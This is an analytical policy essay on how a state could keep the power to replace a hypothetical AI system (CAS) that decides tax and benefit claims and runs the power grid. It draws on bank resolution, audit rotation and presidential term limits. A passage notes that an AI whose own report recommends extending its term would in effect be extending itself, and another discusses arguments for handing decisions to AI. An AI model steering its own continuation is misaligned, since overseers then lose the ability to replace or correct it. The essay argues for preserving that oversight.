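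In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans and identified some good practices that suit CAS. Insurers with the same supplier had proposed to act together if it failed, as the three agencies that use CAS would have to. Some also realised that "step-in rights", which let a customer take over a supplier's operation, are hard to use when the supplier serves other customers from the same systems. If the maker of CAS runs several countries' services from one data centre, the ministry can't simply take over the operation.

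An exit plan costs much less than a standby and clears up a lot of confusion about who does what, but it can easily become a document that nobody believes. DORA requires a plan to be "sufficiently tested", and the PRA asks firms to test theirs "as far as possible", but both phrases are loose enough that a firm could test very little.

### A plan that Switzerland did not use

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required the largest banks to have plans for their own failure, often called "living wills". Authorities would use such a plan to close or restructure a bank without a public bailout, a process called resolution. The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023) describes the biggest test of this system, which came with Credit Suisse in March 2023.

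The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had begun intensive preparations in the summer of 2022. It valued Credit Suisse twice, worked through legal problems with British and American authorities, and cut the time it would need to carry out its plan to five days. Under the plan, shareholders would lose everything and more than 50 billion Swiss francs of the bank's debt would become new shares. The bank would reopen on Monday 20 March with new managers and capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than regulators require. Officials abroad received near-final documents that Saturday, and the plan was ready on Sunday.

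The government chose a takeover by the rival bank UBS instead. It used an emergency decree to deny both banks' shareholders a vote on the deal, and guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses. Regulators had not actively planned for a buyer to take over an entire failing bank of this size. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she was unwilling to let Switzerland experiment by becoming the first country to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023).

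The Swiss authorities feared that imposing losses on bondholders would spread panic in already nervous markets, and they doubted that customers would trust the restructured bank. But 13 large investors interviewed that July said the market had generally expected regulators to use the plan, and most of the people a Swiss expert group interviewed thought a global crisis much less likely than the authorities did. Nobody could know who was right, because such a plan had never been tried on a bank of this size.

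The Financial Stability Board concludes that the plan was workable and the international framework sound, but it helped create that framework and so had a reason to defend it. Staff at the American securities regulator also saw legal difficulties in carrying out the plan. FINMA, however, said it would have gone ahead if the takeover talks had failed. The preparation was also useful in other ways. For example, officials could introduce an emergency lending scheme within days because they had already drafted it.

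A minister with a finished plan for replacing CAS could easily reason as Keller-Sutter did: the plan looks sound on paper, but it has never been used, and another option seems safer at the time. Switzerland's alternative at least ended Credit Suisse as an independent bank, whereas the alternative for CAS is an extension, which would keep the system in service.

By contrast, regulators had little planning information about the American banks that failed that spring. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so quickly that it had only recently come under the rules on planning for failure. A country that requires exit plans only for critical systems could likewise be unprepared if a pilot project becomes critical within a year or two.

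### A yearly partial cutover

The Financial Stability Board recommends more testing and simulation of both decisions and their execution. In *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on control of advanced AI, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call an unused and untested power to stop a system "a claim, not a fact", and want independent observers present when it is tested.

A written plan is weak evidence that a replacement will work, because it depends on many assumptions. The ministry may assume that retired officials will come back, that the standby can handle a full day's claims and that somebody still knows the password for an old payment system. If a plan relies on ten such assumptions and each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. A rehearsal shows which assumptions are wrong while there is still time to fix the plan.

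For benefits, the country could hold a partial cutover every year:

1. An outside body draws one district by lot, with about a tenth of the country's claimants. In the first year the ministry gets two months' notice, and later only a few days.
2. The permissions of CAS lapse in that district for four weeks, so nobody there can consult it.
3. The standby system decides most new claims, about 23,000 in total. Officials decide a fifth of them by hand.
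4. Anyone who has waited more than five days gets a provisional payment. If more than 2% of payments are late, a named official may bring CAS back early, and the rehearsal counts as a failure.
5. People from outside the ministry decide a random sample of the claims again, without seeing the original decisions.
6. The outside body publishes the number of late payments and wrong decisions, the staff time used, and everything that went wrong.

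The ministry could staff the manual part. At half an hour per claim, 4,600 claims would keep about sixteen people busy for the four weeks. If different officials took part each year, the ministry would slowly build a group who had done the work recently. It would also have to teach the work to officials who joined after CAS was introduced.

The harm to claimants is more serious. If the standby gets 7% of claims wrong and CAS gets 5% wrong, a rehearsal causes about 460 additional wrong decisions, assuming the officials do no better than the standby. The ministry would owe those people a fast appeal and back payments. Finding the standby's faults in a rehearsal is still far better than finding them after switching the whole country at once, as TSB did with its customers. The PRA also warns that a test can create new risks, such as data theft.

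Managers may distort a rehearsal's results by bringing in their best staff from other districts, or by letting someone check difficult claims with CAS on a personal account. Drawing the district by lot and giving short notice make this harder. A good record is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even if each rehearsal had a 10% chance of failing, eight in a row would succeed 43% of the time.

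A district is also too small to show whether the standby can handle the full load. The ministry could enlarge the rehearsal as the end of the term approaches, from a tenth of claims to a third and then to all of them for a week. On the grid, engineers could give the crew control of one region for an hour on a mild day, with CAS ready to step in, and practise winter emergencies in a simulator. The crew would still be untested on the real grid in a winter emergency, since nobody would schedule a rehearsal for the coldest night of the year.

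Rehearsals also help with the fear of being the first to rely on a replacement, which influenced the Swiss decision. By the time a minister is asked to make the switch, they have seen the standby system pay a tenth of the country's claimants seven times.

### Staggered terms

CAS's permissions for tax, benefits and the grid all end on the same night. Parliament could give each service its own eight-year term and stagger the end dates, with tax ending in year four, benefits in year six and the grid in year eight. The country would then make a cutover every few years with a team that had done one recently, much as New Zealand moved its taxes one group at a time. A failure would affect one service, and the maker could not threaten to withdraw from all three during a single negotiation.

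Staggering does not prevent procrastination by itself. In the deferral model with costs growing by 10% a year, the official defers whenever replacement costs more than 2.5 times its yearly benefit. If parliament divides CAS into three equal parts, each part has a third of the cost and a third of the benefit. The ratio is unchanged, so an official who would defer replacing the whole system also defers replacing every part.

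It helps more to start with a service that is cheap to move relative to the benefit. Suppose replacing the tax system costs 1 billion and brings half of the yearly benefit, or 0.5 billion. The official's limit for that benefit is 1.25 billion, so the official replaces the tax system on time. Replacing the other services would still cost 9 billion for the other half of the benefit, so the official would defer that unless experience with the tax system, or a standby, cut the cost to 1.25 billion.

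Staggering also means running two systems side by side for years. Benefits depend on tax records, so engineers would have to connect the new tax system to CAS and later replace that connection. Officials may use this extra work as a reason to bring the dates together again. A two-year extension for tax "to match benefits" would sound efficient, but it would put both cutovers back on the same night.

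### Deposits with a third party

The maker of CAS could be required to deposit its data, documentation and, if possible, the model's weights with an independent body such as the national archive. The body would release them if the maker went bankrupt, refused to cooperate or reached the end of its term. This would address both missing records and the power a supplier gains by being the only one who has them. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) lists helpful contract terms for city AI systems, including requirements for update logs, evaluation results and documentation of each version.

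The PRA mentions such deposits, known as escrow, as a temporary way to keep a service running after its supplier has gone, even if they are unsuitable in the long run. For CAS, the deposit contract should limit how long anyone may run the stored copy. Otherwise, someone could easily use the copy to extend the term without the maker.

Storing the deposit costs little, but checking its contents takes skilled people. A deposit made once a year could be twelve versions out of date if CAS changes every month, and an archivist can't tell by looking at the files whether something is missing. Someone independent of the maker should regularly test the deposit, for instance by taking a hundred old claims and working out from the deposit alone why CAS decided them as it did. The deposit also creates a second copy of the whole country's tax and benefit files that thieves could steal.

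### A limit on one system's share

Parliament could cap the share of claims that any one model family decides and the share of the grid it controls. This would keep alternatives in use and stop dependence from growing unnoticed. Under a 60% cap, the other systems would already do at least 40% of the work, so they would have to grow to at most 2.5 times their size when CAS is withdrawn, compared with ten times if CAS did 90% of the work.

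DORA does not go this far. It requires a firm to weigh the risk of relying too heavily on one supplier, but the firm may decide that the benefits are worth it. If every firm reasons this way, a whole industry can end up with the same few suppliers. Half of the money in the ECB's figures went to 30 providers.

A strict limit makes decisions less accurate when one system is clearly the best. If the others get 7% of claims wrong and CAS gets 5% wrong, giving the others 40% of the claims causes 24,000 more wrong decisions a year than giving them all to CAS. Two people with the same circumstances might also get different answers depending on which system handled their claims, and a court might object. The ministry could reduce both problems by sending a sample of claims to two systems and having officials decide the claims on which the systems disagree.

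Suppliers could get around the limit by selling the same underlying model under different names. The limit should therefore apply to the model family, and suppliers should have to disclose which models they use.

### An enforcer that does not use CAS

Someone must insist on these arrangements when the ministry would rather not follow them. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible for each important decision, and an outside checker whom the organisation neither pays nor controls. For CAS, the checker could be a small office that reports to parliament. It would hold the master permission, choose the district for each rehearsal and publish the results.

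The office should also avoid using CAS and other models from the same family, because CAS would give it a one-sided estimate of the harm of a cutover. It would need its own benefit assessors and grid engineers, and would probably work more slowly than a ministry using the best AI available. The office might still depend on the maker's models without knowing it, since its payroll, email or legal database might run on them. It could check by working for a week each year with all of the maker's products switched off.

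The office also needs some power over the maker, and fines may not be enough. Under DORA, overseers can fine a critical technology supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection. The fine is at most 1% of the supplier's average daily turnover per day for up to six months, so the total is less than two days' turnover. The maker of CAS might pay that to keep a contract that brings it 10 billion in extra profit. DORA also lets regulators require financial firms to end their contracts with a supplier that resists an inspection. This is a much stronger threat, but only if the firms can manage without the supplier.

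An office like this can fail even if it stays independent, because the person who holds the master permission would also be afraid of a blackout. FINMA was ready to act in 2023, but the government preferred another solution. Parliament could abolish the office or take away its powers with an ordinary law, so the office can't guarantee that CAS is replaced. But it can make sure that members of parliament know, before they vote, whether the standby worked in the last rehearsal.

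The arrangements also depend on one another. Officials will let a permission expire only if a standby can take over, and they will trust the standby only if they have seen it work.

| Arrangement | Obstacle it addresses | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permissions | CAS stays because nobody acts | A lapse so harmful that officials always renew |
| Standby system | No successor is ready, and switching costs keep growing | Budget cuts, or faults that both systems share |
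| Exit plan | Nobody knows the steps, costs or alternatives | Assumptions that nobody has tested |
| Yearly partial cutover | Staff lose skills, and leaders fear going first | Easy tests, or secret help from CAS |
| Staggered terms | Several services have to move on one night | Extensions that bring the dates together again |
| Deposit with a third party | Records are missing, or only the maker has them | Deposits that are old or incomplete |
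| Limit on one system's share | Dependence grows and rivals disappear | The same model under several names |
| Enforcer that does not use CAS | The people responsible for ending the term rely on CAS | A parliament that overrules or abolishes it |

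## When extending the term is justified

Suppose the standby system passed its last rehearsal and CAS is still better. Parliament could then replace CAS on 31 December, but claimants would be worse off, at least at first. There is an old argument that a country shouldn't make its own people worse off in this way.

### The case for keeping a good incumbent

Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's lack of presidential term limits in *Federalist 72* (1788, available from Teaching American History). He listed five harms of forcing a president out. The president would have less reason to govern well, and more reason to enrich himself or cling to power. The country would lose his experience. It might lose him in an emergency, when even an equally able successor would do damage through inexperience. Policy would become unstable, because new presidents like to prove themselves by undoing their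 predecessors' work.

The harms that concern motives apply more to the maker of CAS than to CAS itself. A maker that knows it will leave in December has little reason to fix faults in October. Losing CAS's experience matters less than losing a president's, because the ministry can store a copy of CAS and question it. Policy can stay stable if the state keeps the rules itself. Emergencies are the hardest part of Hamilton's case to answer, because a war or a severe cold spell could begin in the week of the cutover.

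In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein (writing as Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes much further and argues that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects AIs to become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people. He rejects letting people consult an AI but keep the final say, which he compares to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. By that reasoning, a parliament that removes CAS because of a date it picked eight years ago is overruling a system with better judgment than its own.

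But a term limit replaces one player with another rather than vetoing single moves, so if the successor is also strong, the country loses only the difference in skill between them. It is also hard to tell whether CAS was right to refuse a claim, whereas anyone can see who won a chess game. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog concedes that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable.

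The essay also sets conditions that CAS might not meet. Before people hand over most decisions, they should have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, and the AI should have done well in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. It should also be willing to change its values on reflection rather than lock in its current ones. If the handoff comes early, Bentham's Bulldog wants a legal process that lets humans take back control. An enforceable term limit would be one such process.

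The demand for open-minded values is hard to combine with the demand for testing. CAS earned its record with the values it had at the time, so the more it has revised them since, the less useful that record is for predicting what it will do next. Another problem is that parliament decides who deserves benefits, so CAS would be overstepping if it changed its mind about that. The essay is mostly about far bigger questions, such as how to use resources in space, and doesn't discuss systems like CAS.

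### Why a country might bind itself

*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a precommitment, a decision people make early because they don't trust themselves to make it well later. The limit matters only when the incumbent is popular, since voters would remove an unpopular one anyway. Good performance by CAS therefore can't justify an exception on its own, because the rule was written for that situation. Supporters of the rule accept that it will sometimes remove an incumbent worth keeping, and expect to gain more than they lose over many terms.

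People may become worse at judging an incumbent over time because they prefer what they already know, and because good rivals stay out of contests they expect to lose. Eventually the incumbent seems to be the only option. Simón Bolívar, who led much of South America to independence, warned that people get used to obeying a long-serving ruler, but he reversed his position once he held office. Hamilton argued that some leaders are irreplaceable, but Ginsburg and colleagues remark that the list of people who have made such claims invites scepticism.

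Precommitment could also favour the AI. A Forethought interview with Adelstein discusses whether a handoff should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast". Nobody could correct an irreversible handoff that turned out to be a mistake, whereas a mistaken term limit would leave the country with a second-best system for one term.

Ginsburg and colleagues think that term limits are blunt. Suppose being in office is worth 10 percentage points in an election, and amending the constitution to allow another term takes two-thirds of the vote. A president with 62% support would win even without that advantage but still has to leave, while one with 70% can amend the constitution and stay. They therefore treat a term limit as a default that an incumbent can overcome with unusually strong support. As an alternative, they consider letting incumbents run again but requiring more votes,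 such as 55% if being in office is worth five points. Likewise, if the judges in a trial lean towards CAS by six points, CAS should have to win at least 56% of the comparisons.

They found little evidence on whether a politician's advantage grows with time in office, and assumed it doesn't. If it did, they say, term limits would be easier to justify. CAS's advantage probably does grow, because each year more offices close and more companies build their software around it.

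Even a sensible extension can start a bad habit. Publius Philo was close to capturing the city of Palaeopolis when his year as consul was about to end, so the Roman senate let him keep his command. Niccolò Machiavelli, in *That prolonged commands brought Rome to servitude* (Standard Ebooks), accepts that the senate did what it thought best. But as the wars moved further from Rome, extensions seemed more necessary and became more common. Fewer men learned to command, and soldiers became loyal to their general instead of the senate, which helped Caesar overthrow the republic. Machiavelli wrote about 1,500 years after Caesar, and historians would add many other causes. Still, the loss of trained commanders closely parallels the situation with CAS, because nobody else learns to decide claims while CAS decides them all.

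### Two identical extensions

Two hypothetical benefits ministries each ask their parliament to keep CAS for another year because it is the best system available. Both parliaments agree, in the same words and by the same majority.

The prepared ministry could replace CAS within a month. Its standby already decides 30% of the 3 million claims a year and gets 7% of them wrong, compared with 5% for CAS. Moving the other 2.1 million claims to the standby would cause about 42,000 more wrong decisions a year, so the ministry has a real reason to wait.

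The dependent ministry has no standby and would need two years to prepare one. It also says that CAS gets 5% of claims wrong, though it has no good way to check. Late payments are easy to count, but to find wrongly refused claims, somebody has to decide the same claims independently. The ministry has come to depend on CAS so much that it no longer has the people to do this.

The two extensions therefore say different things about CAS. Suppose there is a 20% chance that CAS has a serious fault nobody has noticed. The prepared ministry compares CAS with the standby and has people review the disagreements, which would reveal such a fault four times out of five. Parliament would then refuse the extension. The chance that CAS has the fault, given that parliament extended its term, is

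(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

The parliament of the ministry that depends on CAS would have extended the term whether or not CAS had the fault, so the chance of the fault is still 20% after the vote. The vote is evidence of the ministry's dependence on CAS but not of the system's quality.

The extensions also differ in how many wrong decisions could follow if someone discovers a fault later. Suppose CAS turns out to mishandle 1% of claims, and its maker can't correct it. If CAS were deciding all 3 million claims a year, it would make 2,500 wrong decisions a month. These would continue for at most one more month at the prepared ministry, but for two years at the dependent one, for a total of 60,000.

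### Conditions for an extension

Two of the main reasons for limiting the term of CAS were unnoticed faults and the maker's power over the state. Both are much weaker in the prepared ministry. An extension is easiest to defend when people have already dealt with the dangers that the limit was for, which suggests four conditions:

1. **A successor was ready.** Someone outside the ministry has recently seen it do the work.
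2. **The decision did not rest on the incumbent's advice.** CAS may supply records, but other people estimate the harm of replacing it.
3. **The extension is short and has an end.** The original law sets the maximum length, and parliament can use it only once per term.
4. **The reasons are public.** They name the problem that justifies the delay and say how anyone can tell when it is over.

Having a replacement ready matters most, because without one parliament has no real choice about whether to extend the term. Requiring one also gives officials a useful incentive, since a ministry that hopes to keep CAS has to pay for the system that could replace it.

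The condition on advice guards against what Kokotajlo calls decision-handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs*. If a minister extends the term because a report from CAS recommends it, CAS has in effect extended its own term. Members of parliament could ask themselves whether they would vote the same way without that report.

Lebanon shows why the law should limit the number of extensions as well as their length. In 1995 it amended its constitution to give President Elias Hrawi three more years, as a one-time exception. In 2004 it extended the term of his successor, Émile Lahoud, too. Ginsburg and colleagues, citing Bolivia's constitution of 1880, suggest applying any change in term length only to later office-holders. If parliament decided that eight years was too short, the next system would get the longer term and CAS would still be replaced on schedule.

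Publishing the reasons for an extension lets a rival supplier or a claimants' group challenge them. For the system that runs the grid, some details would help an attacker, so the ministry might publish the test results and show the weaknesses only to a parliamentary committee.

The European Union already has a rule of this kind for company auditors. A listed company, bank or insurer may normally keep the same audit firm for at most ten years, according to the text of the law in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), by CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, attributes the limit to the "familiarity threat" to an auditor's independence. Countries can raise the maximum to up to twenty years if the company holds a public tender for the work, and Accountancy Europe (2022) counted 18 that allow some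 such extension. After the maximum, a regulator may grant at most two more years, and even then the company must run a selection procedure, according to CEAOB (2021). In Britain, *The Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors Regulations 2016* also require the regulator to be satisfied that the circumstances are exceptional.

An audit firm therefore has to compete to stay, and an outsider has to approve the final two years. The tender is the weak point because it can double the term even though the incumbent has the advantage of already knowing the accounts. Auditors are also much easier to replace than CAS, since other firms do the same work for other clients every year.

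### When no successor is ready

Some emergencies can't meet these conditions, because they are emergencies only if nothing can take over. Others can. Suppose war breaks out on 20 December and the standby is ready. Parliament can keep CAS until the end of March, publish its reasons and meet all four conditions. Hamilton's argument is also strongest in this case, where the trouble comes from outside and the replacement's only fault is being new.

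The situation is different if the successor fails its trial in November and there is no alternative. The conditions rule out an extension, but stopping CAS would leave families without rent money. No sensible parliament would do that to protect a rule. It should keep CAS running and treat the missed replacement as a failure to carry out the law, with consequences that an ordinary extension wouldn't have.

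Ginsburg and colleagues describe limits on emergency powers that could help. South Africa's constitution allows a state of emergency for 21 days, after which parliament can extend it by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need 60%. The higher threshold would do little to restrain an extension for CAS, though, because members who all feared a blackout would all vote for it.

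The other arrangement is a caretaker government, which runs a country until an election without the usual politicians in charge. CAS could stay on as a caretaker that keeps paying benefits but takes on no new services and has no part in choosing its successor. The maker would recover its costs but earn no profit, and an outside body would take over the replacement project from the ministry. Parliament would have to put these terms in the original contract, because by November the maker could refuse them.

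A system kept on as a caretaker can still become permanent, as the repeated 90-day orders to keep old American power plants running suggest. Harsh terms make that less attractive to the maker and the ministry, but the system still can't be replaced if nobody has built a successor.

### Leaving with a chance to return

Parliament could instead rule out merit-based extensions and let the maker of CAS bid again after a break. Ginsburg and colleagues found that a ban on consecutive terms was historically the most common kind of presidential term limit. About 27% of constitutions with fixed presidential terms let a president serve several terms, but not two in a row.

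Hamilton thought temporary exclusion from office was nearly as bad as permanent exclusion, because a president's return would always be "remote and precarious". Temporary exclusion is less of a problem for an AI company, which can sell to other countries in the meantime and come back with a better product. A period out of service would also show whether the country can manage without CAS, which an extension can't show.

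The harm from replacing CAS depends on how long it is excluded. If the prepared ministry's standby never improved, eight years without CAS would cause about 336,000 more wrong decisions, compared with 84,000 for two years. If CAS then won the contract back, the country would also pay for a second cutover. The two cutovers would cost 3 billion in total, assuming a standby that keeps the cost of each at 1.5 billion.

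The successor could also be a placeholder. The Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo stepped down in favour of his vice president in 1938, citing the American two-term tradition, and took the presidency back a few years later. If everyone expects CAS to return in two years, staff will put off learning the new system and companies will keep their old connections. The maker should therefore have to win an open competition to return, and the interim system should come from a different model family.

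For benefits and tax, requiring the system to sit out for two years is probably a better rule than extending its term on merit, because people can get most of the additional mistakes corrected on appeal. On the power grid, removing the system and later bringing it back requires two risky cutovers, and a mistake can cut off power before anyone can appeal. A short extension until spring, with a successor ready, is easier to defend there.
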